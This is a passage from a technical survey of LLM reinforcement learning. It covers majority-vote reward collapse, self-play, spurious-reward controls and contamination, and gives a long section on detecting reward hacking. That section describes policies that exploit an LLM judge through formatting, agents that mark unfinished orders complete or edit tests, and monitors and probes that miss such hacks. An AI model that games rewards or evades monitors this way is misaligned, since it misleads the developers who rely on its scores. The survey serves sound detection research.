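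*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tracks both quantities in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), calling them label accuracy and reward accuracy. High reward accuracy can give a false impression of what the policy is learning. With a correct label, all eight responses in the example would earn 0 and the policy would learn nothing from them. With the majority label, each response that answers 12 has an advantage of +1.29 and each of the others has −0.77, so the GRPO update makes the wrong answer more likely. If two of the other five responses had been correct, the update would have made them less likely too.

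The correct rewards also disappear as training proceeds. Once all eight responses give 12 as the answer, every reward for this question is wrong and the training reward is at its maximum.

### Why these rewards sharpen what the model already favours

He and colleagues analyse majority rewards using a standard training objective, which rewards the majority answer and penalises movement away from the current policy. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, and β the strength of the penalty. An update that fully optimised this objective would change p to

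p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, three updates take p from 37.5% to 55%, then 71%, then 83%. Real updates move only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that p still approaches 100% if the majority answer stays the same. When they trained a model on each of four problems separately, p started between 7% and 15% and exceeded 98% after 50 steps.

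The formula does not include correctness, so training reinforces whichever answer the model already favours, right or wrong. Rewarding the model's own confidence has a similar effect. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems with such a reward. The model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems, and on the other 22 the model only became more certain.

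One result in their paper does not fit this account. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer over 1,024 attempts was right on 50.8% of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. After training on these problems with majority rewards, single attempts were right 68.1% of the time. If training had only made the model give its initial majority answers more consistently, accuracy would have ended near 51%. The majority must have switched from wrong to right on about five problems, perhaps because practice on some problems helped with others.

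He et al. regard this as a real gain in ability, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the model trained on the test questions, though without their answers. The model may also have seen some of these public problems in its earlier training data.

### Early gains followed by collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority rewards and once with the true answers. On three sets of competition problems, the model trained with majority rewards at first matched or outperformed the one trained with true answers. Later, its reward accuracy and test scores fell while its training reward kept rising.

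They also tried five kinds of self-generated reward and varied four training settings. Nearly every combination eventually deteriorated. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

The policy collapsed sooner when the vote included more responses. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per question and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass through the training data with eight or fewer. A larger vote identifies the policy's most common answer more reliably, but it also reinforces that answer more strongly, whether or not it is right.

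The type of reward affected how the policy failed. One reward was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. Each extra token lowers the product, so the policy learned to give very short answers. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per token, and the policy learned to repeat predictable text. Majority voting and a measure of how far the model's predictions are from uniform guessing both deteriorated more slowly.

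The starting model also mattered. With majority rewards, Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy was near zero by step 200, while a model of the same size and family that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed above 0.8. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. Within a model family, larger models tended to collapse sooner.

He and colleagues suggest using the speed of collapse to choose a model for ordinary reinforcement learning. They record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training with true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. A developer would need an answer key to run the test, because measuring reward accuracy means comparing each reward with the true one. He and colleagues nevertheless say that the test needs no true answers.

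### Why a few problems can be safer than many

Majority rewards did not always lead to collapse. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems using three random seeds each and got the same result every time. Training on 40 competition problems was also stable and improved results on a different competition.

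In one extreme case, a model was trained on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After step 100, none of the labels matched the true answers, yet scores on two outside tests still improved. A gain on an outside test therefore does not show that the labels were correct. He et al. cite work that attributes the early gains from self-generated rewards to learning the expected answer format, which a model can also learn from wrong labels.

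The researchers suspect that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from the starting model as the one trained on 512.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a fuller explanation based on interactions between tasks. In its mathematical model, each problem has its own parameter, and all problems share one that shifts every answer in the same direction. The shared parameter could represent a preference for a particular number or format. With N problems, each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one receives signal from every problem.

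As long as the policy is undecided on most problems, a small shared preference grows. It stops growing once the policy has settled on separate answers, but this takes longer when there are more problems. Above a critical number of problems, the policy ends up giving the same answer to all of them. That number is roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

where δ is the size of the initial shared preference, λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, and G depends on the policy's initial confidence. For problems with two possible answers and three votes each, G is 0.51 when the policy gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, and 0.057 when it does so 73% of the time. If δ is 0.01 and λ is 0.1, the critical number is about 900 in the first case and 8,000 in the second. When the initial confidence is above 79%, a small shared preference dies out however many problems there are.

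Simulations agreed with the formula. In experiments with a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory's predictions for individual Transformer runs were right no more often than predicting collapse every time. A bonus for varied answers stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but a different shared failure then appeared and accuracy still suffered.

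If the mechanism also operates in large models, it is a problem for systems like R-Zero. They train on a large supply of new questions and deliberately choose those on which the solver is undecided, and both conditions favour collapse in Ding's model.

### Filtering tasks and deciding when to stop

R-Zero's filter keeps a question only if the share of answers that match the label is close to half. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice in such systems. The filter removes questions the solver has mastered and those on which it is confidently wrong. But the remaining labels rest on narrow votes, and the filter tends to keep ambiguous questions, as the previous section explained.

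Aiming for a 50% success rate did not help Absolute Zero either, even though its answer keys are reliable. When Chae and colleagues gave its proposer a reward that peaked at that rate, final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

Wang and colleagues filter questions and answers by novelty instead. They first ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked in round 4 and began its main decline in round 9. Reward variance, the randomness of the policy's outputs and two measures of variety in wording all fluctuated without clearly signalling the decline in advance.

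Their own measure, learnable information gain, did give one. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers and then test how well it predicts the text of the next round:

gain = average prediction loss on the new round − average prediction loss on the previous round

If the small model's loss is 1.5 on the old text and 1.9 on the new, the gain is 0.4. A gain of zero means the new round contains little that the small model had not already learned. In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern for five other methods. Their system, ATRI, gives more weight to novel questions and answers, and it stops training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds.

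The measure responds to novelty, whether or not the new text is correct. A round of garbled questions would be hard to predict and could have a high gain. High gain therefore does not show that the training is working, though low gain is still a reason to stop.

### Gains on outside benchmarks

Despite the risk of collapse, self-play can improve results on tests kept out of the loop. Yu and colleagues compared several methods on five mathematics benchmarks and four covering other subjects. Their method, R-Few, adds a small amount of human data to R-Zero. General-Reasoner was trained on the full collection of about 232,000 questions that R-Few samples from.

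| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base, average score | Qwen3-8B-Base, average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The Absolute Zero result is encouraging because the model practised only programming tasks yet improved at mathematics and science. Yu and colleagues took the Absolute Zero scores from another paper. R-Zero's gains were uneven, with the smaller model gaining 18 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but only 0.7 on AMC competition problems. The results also depend on when training stops. In the *R-Diverse* experiments, R-Zero had lost nearly all its gain by the fifth round.

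Chae and colleagues tested whether Absolute Zero lets a model solve problems it previously couldn't, using pass@k on programming and mathematics benchmarks. The trained models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, beat their starting versions when k, the number of attempts, was small. When k was large, the starting versions did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Self-play therefore seems to have made the models more reliable without widening the range of problems they could solve.

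They also argue mathematically that Absolute Zero cannot reach solutions that the starting model gives zero probability. In practice, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the argument matters mainly for solutions too rare to appear in sampling.

### Self-play from random starting weights

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both start with models already trained on a great deal of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two randomly initialised models, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs in a minimal programming language, a computer runs them, and the learner trains by predicting their output one byte at a time.

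Cowsik and colleagues reward the generator when learning from a program's output would change the learner in much the same direction as its recent training did. Predictable output changes the learner very little, and they expect random output to change it in unrelated directions. If the reward were instead for output that is hard to predict, the generator could earn it with a program that prints random bytes.

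The learner did not train on any natural text, images, speech, music or DNA, but its prediction loss on such data fell steadily with more computing power. When the programs came from a fixed distribution instead, the loss fell much more slowly, so the generator's adaptation to the learner probably mattered.

This is strong evidence that self-made data can teach patterns that also occur in natural data. The loop also avoids wrong labels, because the correct next byte is whatever the program printed. But natural data did influence the experiment indirectly, because Cowsik and colleagues chose training settings by comparing prediction loss on web text and DNA. The results for images, speech and music are therefore the cleaner test. Predicting bytes better is also very different from being able to solve a mathematics problem or carry out a task.

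### How much outside checking is enough?

A model can sometimes grade itself reliably when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression, then checked whether it used the right numbers and reached the target. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200, then recovered to above 0.5, and the true success rate kept rising. The result depended on how the checking instructions were worded. One of the two wordings failed with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but both worked with the instruction-tuned model, whose accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

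Formal proofs allow a stricter check, because a program can verify every step and does not become less reliable as the policy improves. He et al. point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained on millions of mathematics problems that software had translated into a formal language. But the proof checker guarantees only that the formal statement follows. If the translation was wrong, the policy is rewarded for proving a different statement from the one in the original problem.

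He et al. did not test whether occasional proof checks would prevent collapse. The closest evidence is the arithmetic experiment by Egashira et al., which needed an exact check at every second step to prevent collapse.

Yu and colleagues tested whether a small amount of human data could stabilize self-play. Their method, R-Few, uses about 2,300 human questions in its 1% version and about 11,600 in its 5% version. The question writer sees up to five of them as examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions, keeping those with a mid-range success rate. For the 8-billion-parameter model, R-Few's average score was 1.4 points higher than R-Zero's with 1% of the human data and 3.0 points higher with 5%. Scores still levelled off, but later than with R-Zero.

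*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps training the judge alongside the question writer and the solver. The system creates pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how it was produced. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer should beat the question writer's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to subtasks should beat one written in a single attempt. The judge learns to prefer the response expected to be better, so its own earlier scores do not determine what it learns.

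Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero improved through at least ten iterations, while the systems they compared it with began to get worse after two. But the judge starts as an existing reward model, so it already reflects outside preferences before self-play begins. Assembled answers may also tend to be longer, so the judge could partly be learning to prefer length.

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) train a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained, using real experiments as the outside check. The true reward would be the improvement each change produces, but measuring it requires a full training run. They estimate that testing all 25,600 proposals in a modest reinforcement learning run would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

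LM2LM uses a second language model to predict the gain from each proposal. This predictor has the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt and is never retrained. Its predictions are the proposer's reward, so the proposer can learn to write proposals that the predictor overrates. To counter this, the system periodically takes the proposals with the highest predicted gains, runs the experiments and adds the measured results to the predictor's prompt. The predictor largely kept its accuracy with these updates, but eventually ranked proposals worse than chance without them.

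Lin and colleagues judged the final proposer by running its proposals on model-development tasks it had not trained on. They measured the gain as how much the new model's prediction loss fell compared with a standard recipe. Some tasks involved ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, and others involved diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in several steps. Gains for the two groups are in different units, so they cannot be compared with each other.

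| Proposer | Average gain, ordinary models | Proposals that made them worse | Average gain, diffusion models | Proposals that made them worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 experiments in its prompt | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 | 13.9% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 experiments in its prompt | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained with LM2LM | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 | 7.6% |

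These gains are convincing because they come from real training runs rather than from the predictor that supplied the reward. The trained proposer had the highest average gain in both groups, although 39.2% of its proposals for ordinary models made them worse. Running only the highest-rated proposals can reveal ideas that the predictor overrates, but it may miss good ideas with low predicted gains.

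## How is reward hacking detected during training?

In April 2026, Jinyan Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* described a case of reward hacking found by accident. Su was training four models with four mixtures of rewards each, and one of the 16 runs looked odd. That run used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and GPT-4o assigned the reward by comparing each response with a reference answer. After about 400 steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had never trained on, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

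At the end of training, GPT-4o marked as correct 31.3% of the model's responses to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. (The post does not explain why this is so far below the peak in the training curve.) Su then searched the same responses for the reference answer or its main words and found them in only 6.7%. About 40 of the 47 responses GPT-4o had accepted did not contain the answer. The untrained model had scored 5.3% with the judge and 8.0% on the word search, so training had apparently taught it no new facts. Testing on held-out questions did not expose the problem because GPT-4o was still the grader.

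To rule out a noisy judge, Su had GPT-4o grade the responses five times. The average was 33.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and at least 95% of the responses got the same grade every time. The judge was making the same mistakes consistently, so repeated grading would not have removed them.

The suspect run's responses were longer than those of other runs and full of headers, bullet points and sections titled "Key context". Su tested whether this structure affected the grades by having GPT-4o, and later GPT-5, add structure to responses without changing the answers. GPT-4o then regraded them.

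| Responses from | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Suspect run, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained model, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Suspect run, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting alone more than tripled the untrained model's SimpleQA score, which is good evidence that this judge favoured structured answers. The results for the suspect run are less clear. Su writes that its scores barely moved because it already used the style the judge favoured, but GPT-4o's reformatting raised its SimpleQA score by 10 points. Su also doesn't report checking whether the rewriting models corrected any answers. Removing the formatting from the suspect run's responses would have been a more direct test.

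Su later switched to a judge with a much shorter prompt and never saw the behaviour again. Nobody repeated the run with the original judge, so it is unclear how much depended on the prompt and how much on chance.

### Comparing two rewards

Su's word search was a simple reference reward to compare with the training reward. The exploitation rate for rubrics uses the same kind of comparison, but the self-internalization gap doesn't require a second judge.

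However, a gap between the two rewards does not show that the policy is hacking. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent matches orders with delivery records. The score the agent sees is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete, while a hidden program checks how many orders it handled correctly. Three scripted attempts at a six-order task show the difficulty.

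| What the agent did | Visible score | Orders handled correctly | Visible score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six, made honest mistakes on three | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Worked on three, marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Worked on three, removed the other three from its list | 100% | 50% | 50% |

All three attempts have the same gap, but only the last two manipulated the score. Kezendirane separates these two from the first by undoing the suspicious action, such as by restoring the removed orders, and recomputing the visible score. This works only for tricks already listed.

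The same ambiguity affects tests of code. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems, each with an exploitable verifier and a secure one, and uses the difference between their rewards to measure hacking. Many of the differences came from genuine attempts that had bugs but passed the exploitable verifier. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of hacking in programming tasks, uses hidden tests to detect it. These tests wrongly flagged some legitimate attempts that failed a single hidden test and missed a hack that passed them all.

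Both causes give the policy credit for incorrect work, so a developer should distrust the training reward. But hacking is more urgent, because the same trick may work on many other tasks.

### Changes that should leave a fair score alone

A fair judge should give the same content the same score in a different layout. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned this idea into a routine test. For each response, they produce five versions with different formatting but the same content, and five with reworded or condensed content but the same formatting. The judge scores them all, which gives

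format effect = original score − average score of the reformatted versions

content effect = original score − average score of the reworded versions

G = format effect / (format effect + content effect)

The test flags a response when G exceeds 0.6, meaning that the score depends mostly on formatting. In one example of a real improvement, the format effect was 0.08 and the content effect was 0.15, so G was 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.15) = 0.35. In an example of exploitation, the format effect was 0.31, and the content effect was −0.12 because changing the content had raised the score. G is then 0.31 / (0.31 − 0.12) = 1.6, which is outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1, but the test would still flag the response.

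The complete detector also tracks how closely the judge's scores follow human ratings and looks for right answers with invalid reasoning. Akter and colleagues tested it on 1,200 human-labelled examples from language-model tasks such as summarising and following instructions. They report a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, so about a quarter of the alarms were false and the detector missed about a fifth of the hacks. These figures match those for the best of eight combinations of task and judge, while the averages over all eight were 72.0% for precision and 75.6% for recall. In runs with ten checkpoints, the alarm typically came three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline in quality.

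### What an alarm is worth

Those results come from data in which 17.1% of the examples involved hacking. Early in training the share may be far lower, and precision falls with it. The detector's false-positive rate was 6.2%. If that rate and the recall of 78.6% stay the same, 10,000 responses would give these results:

| Share of responses that hack | Hacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
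|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | 1,344 | 514 | 72% |
| 1% | 79 | 614 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 619 | 1% |

If 1% of responses contain reward hacks, the detector would flag about 1,700 responses in an update with 25,000, like the one in the MiMo-V2.6 report, and 1,500 of those flags would be false. Passing the flagged responses to a second detector with the same error rates would raise the share that are real hacks from 11% to 62%, but only if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. Two language models would probably make some of the same mistakes.

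The number of alarms can still be informative even when individual alarms are unreliable. The detector flags 6.9% of responses when 1% are hacks and 18.6% when 17.1% are, so a rise of that size during training is worth investigating. It does not prove hacking, because the false-positive rate can rise too. For example, a policy that learns to organise good answers under headings may set off a detector that looks for unusual formatting.

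*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* gives a small example of an alarm that responds to any large change. The paper measured how well an older policy's logs covered a new policy's choices in the word game Wordle. Coverage fell to zero for every hacking policy tested, but it also fell below the reliability threshold for the best honest policy. None of six such measures passed a preregistered test for being specific to hacking. The experiment used a single seed and a model with half a billion parameters.

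### Reading the attempts with a second model

A monitor is a model that reads a policy's attempts and looks for signs of hacking. It needs no reference answer, but it must understand the task. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 responses and agent attempts from six public datasets. The table omits one of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, because its provider withdrew it before testing finished. The last two columns separate the datasets in which an agent uses tools over many turns from the rest.

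| Monitor | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Accuracy, multi-turn tool use | Accuracy, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.1% | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four strongest monitors scored 10.7 to 15.9 points lower on the tool-use data, mostly because they missed more hacks. The tool-use attempts are long, but they also differ from the others in task, format and type of hack, so length may not be the cause. The lower scores are more relevant because most agent training now produces attempts like these.

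Training a monitor on examples of reward hacking does not reliably improve its detection of hacks in new datasets. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. They measured AUC, the probability that the monitor gives a random hack a higher suspicion score than a random honest response. AUC improved on five datasets but fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on the other.

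Detection also depends on the monitor's instructions and on what material it can compare. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 synthetic coding attempts, 249 of them honest. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when given one attempt at a time and 63% when given several together. The paper calls this score the "detection rate", but it is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest attempts, not the share of hacks caught. Random guessing on a balanced set would score about 50%, so 45% is very poor. The weaker models in *RH-Detect* did much better on data that included the same 517 attempts, though with a different prompt and measure.

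Few of these benchmarks focus on honest failures, which a monitor can easily mistake for hacks. Kezendirane had monitors read 60 attempts by a small agent at a version of the order task with four required orders. The agent had tried to manipulate the score in 14 attempts and failed honestly in 35.

| Monitor | Manipulation caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, strict prompt | 13 | 20 |
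| Llama 3.1 8B, broader prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broader prompt | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Rewriting the prompt only let the small monitor trade false alarms for missed hacks, while the stronger monitor did better on the two combined. With only 14 positive cases, the estimated difference between the models is imprecise, but it makes sense that the two rules did best, because they describe exactly the two known tricks. A program should check for any trick that a developer can describe precisely.

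### Finding when hacking began

Real training runs seldom have a record of when hacking started, which makes it hard to test whether a detector finds it in time. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues addressed this with CHERRL, a testbed that plants a known bias in a rubric judge. The training reward is the ordinary rubric score plus a 0.5 bonus when a response has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain layout. The researchers can see when the policy starts earning the bonus because the system records it separately from the rubric score.

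Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs that trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets with each of the four biases. Hacking is counted as starting at the first step where both the bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature exceed set thresholds. This ranged from step 68 to step 478. Hacking started earlier when responses with the feature also tended to be good ones at the beginning of training, probably because training then reinforced the feature along with the good answers. With the self-praise bonus, the score on health questions fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 after it, whereas training without a bias raised the score to 47.4.

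Wang and colleagues then built an auditing agent, a language model that investigates the training logs with search and calculation tools. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early and late responses, proposes a trick the policy may have learned, counts how often it occurs and estimates when it began. In five of the six runs, its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference point. In the sixth, it was 82 steps late, but hacking grew slowly in that run and the estimate was still within the range of plausible starting points.

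General coding agents based on Claude also noticed the hacking in all six runs but were less accurate about when it began. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed it in three of the six. A slow change in style may be invisible in any single response, and Su's case also came to light through comparison with 15 normal runs. Because all six runs in this test contained hacking, the test can't measure the rate of false alarms. An agent searching for hacking might also report it in a run that has none.

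### Looking inside the model

A developer with access to the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads these numbers, can flag possible hacking before the model finishes its response. It takes almost no compute to run, but training it requires labelled examples of hacking.

The labels used to train a monitor affect what it learns to detect. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a classifier on activations from one model fine-tuned to hack and another that was not, so the classifier may partly learn to tell the two models apart. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead labels individual attempts, using 173,561 programming attempts by Qwen3-8B. It compares monitors trained to recognise every attempt at hacking with monitors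 trained only on hacks that fooled the visible tests.

When the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained to flag only successful hacks had an AUC between 0.13 and 0.65 for detecting all attempts, so some tended to rate hacking as less suspicious than honest work. They had probably learned to recognise success more than cheating, because their training data labelled failed hacks as clean. Monitors trained on all attempts reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.998. The best of these that needed no extra pass through the language model combined activations with features of the finished code and took 8 milliseconds.

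Those accuracies may not carry over to subtler hacks. Where the agent could edit the tests, 98.2% of the labelled hacks involved editing them, which leaves visible traces. The training and test sets used different problems, but the same model produced all the attempts.

### When alarms become penalties

Lowering the reward whenever a detector flags a response can reduce hacking, but it makes the detector part of the training reward, so the detector no longer provides independent evidence of whether the policy is hacking. Suppose a detector flagged 30% of responses before the penalty was added and flags 2% afterwards. The policy may have stopped hacking, or it may still be hacking in ways the detector misses. Both would avoid the penalty, so the drop in flags doesn't show which happened.

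In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each experiment with ten seeds and found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how useful it was once training penalized the outputs it flagged.

Jiang and colleagues' probe stayed accurate throughout training even when they used it as a strong penalty. The share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the policy still produced honest, correct solutions. The researchers could verify this because their labels came from hidden tests and a separate judge, not from the probe. A developer who uses penalties therefore needs another detector, or regular human checks, that never affect the reward.

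### Hacks that still get through

The reformatting test cannot detect a reward hack that still works after the layout changes. Akter and colleagues tested it on 450 responses that contained confident falsehoods, agreement with the user's mistaken views, or invented citations, and it detected only 11% to 18% of them. Tracking the judge's agreement with human ratings detected 67% to 71%, but this requires people to keep rating responses as the policy changes.

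Monitors can overlook a trick that their instructions do not name. In Kezendirane's order task, an agent can also raise the share of completed orders by adding easy orders that nobody asked for. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged none of 30 scripted examples, even though its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. It usually described the extra orders correctly but did not connect them with the score. In the follow-up test, the small Llama monitor flagged all 25 examples of the trick and none of 25 similar examples without it, but its explanations described things that had not happened, which could mislead an investigator.

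Deshpande and colleagues found that models had more trouble detecting hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than hacks visible in the form of the code. Their human reviewers recognised both kinds well. Comparing two judges' rewards misses any hack that fools both, such as the self-praising refusals described earlier.

To find the hacks a detector missed, a developer has to check the responses it didn't flag. If people read 300 of these responses, chosen at random, and find no hacks, the true share among unflagged responses is probably below 1%. At that rate, a training update of 25,000 attempts could still contain up to 250 missed hacks.

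## Did the reward teach the model anything it could not already do?

A model's score can rise during training for reasons unrelated to the reward. To measure how much of the gain this explains, a developer can train the same model on the same prompts for the same number of steps, with a reward that carries no information about correctness. The simplest control gives each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. Another rewards format alone, for example by giving 1 to any response that puts its final answer in a box.

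A reward decided by coin toss accepts half of all wrong responses and rejects half of all correct ones, so J is zero. Rad and colleagues' analysis implies that the policy should then drift without learning, but Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that it can learn a great deal. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba mathematics model, and tested it on MATH-500.

| Reward during training | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
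|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

Random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from rewards based on correct answers. Without the random-reward control, a developer would have attributed all 29.1 points to the correct answers, which added only 7.7.

Other model families gained little. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found that random rewards barely helped Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually made it worse. A developer therefore can't rely on a control result from another model.

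### A control that needs no training

Some of these gains may only make up for a poor starting prompt. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reported a prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples, which require no training.

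Wu and colleagues tested the models before reinforcement learning, with and without the official chat template, the fixed text that marks the parts of a conversation. The template sharply lowered the scores of the Qwen base models, which had not been trained on such text. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back up to its original score without the template. A developer should therefore try several prompts on the original model, choose the best one using questions outside the test, and measure the gain from the model's test score with that prompt.

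### Does the update rule favour old habits?

One explanation for the rest of the gain is that GRPO limits how far an update may move each word's probability, say to within 20% of its old value. Once the probability has passed a limit, training stops pushing it further in that direction but can still push it back. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes are equally common, so they cancel out within the limits, but only the pushes back remain beyond them.

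A word with a probability of 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, and the corrections at the two limits roughly balance. A word with a probability of 85% has limits of 68% and 102%. Its probability can never reach 102%, so it only receives the upward correction, and training gradually strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to this clipping bias. If Qwen already has useful habits, such as working through a problem in code, random rewards make them more frequent. A model without such habits gains nothing, which would explain the difference between model families.

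Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive an upper bound on the total effect of clipping and conclude that the bias is too small to act as a learning signal. Clipping made the models' outputs more predictable, but that alone did not improve accuracy. They propose that random rewards do damage by reinforcing wrong responses, and that they damage a more accurate model less because it writes fewer wrong responses. That explains why random rewards might do little harm to a strong model, but it is less clear why they would improve one.

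Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and conclude that recall of test answers cannot be the whole explanation. The QwQ result is weak evidence for this, because Alibaba developed both QwQ and Qwen2.5 and the experiments mainly used MATH-500. The Llama result is more relevant, but it conflicts with what Wu and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues also cite a paper by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered performance.

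### Did the model already know the answers?

Contamination means that a model's earlier training data included test questions or answers. Wu and colleagues tested for it by giving models the first 60% of each problem's text and checking whether they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Problems | Completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed by Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
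| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. In one case, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the question exactly and answered it correctly. On the last two benchmarks, which are newer than the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions.

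A model that has memorized the answers might still score poorly before training if it rarely writes them in the expected format. Wu and colleagues suggest that random rewards first teach the model the format, and that it then produces the memorized answers.

To test this, they built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. Its numbers are integers from 0 to 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes made from them. Because the expressions are random, the model cannot have memorised them. The answers are often long decimals that a model seldom gets exactly right, so the reward is graded:

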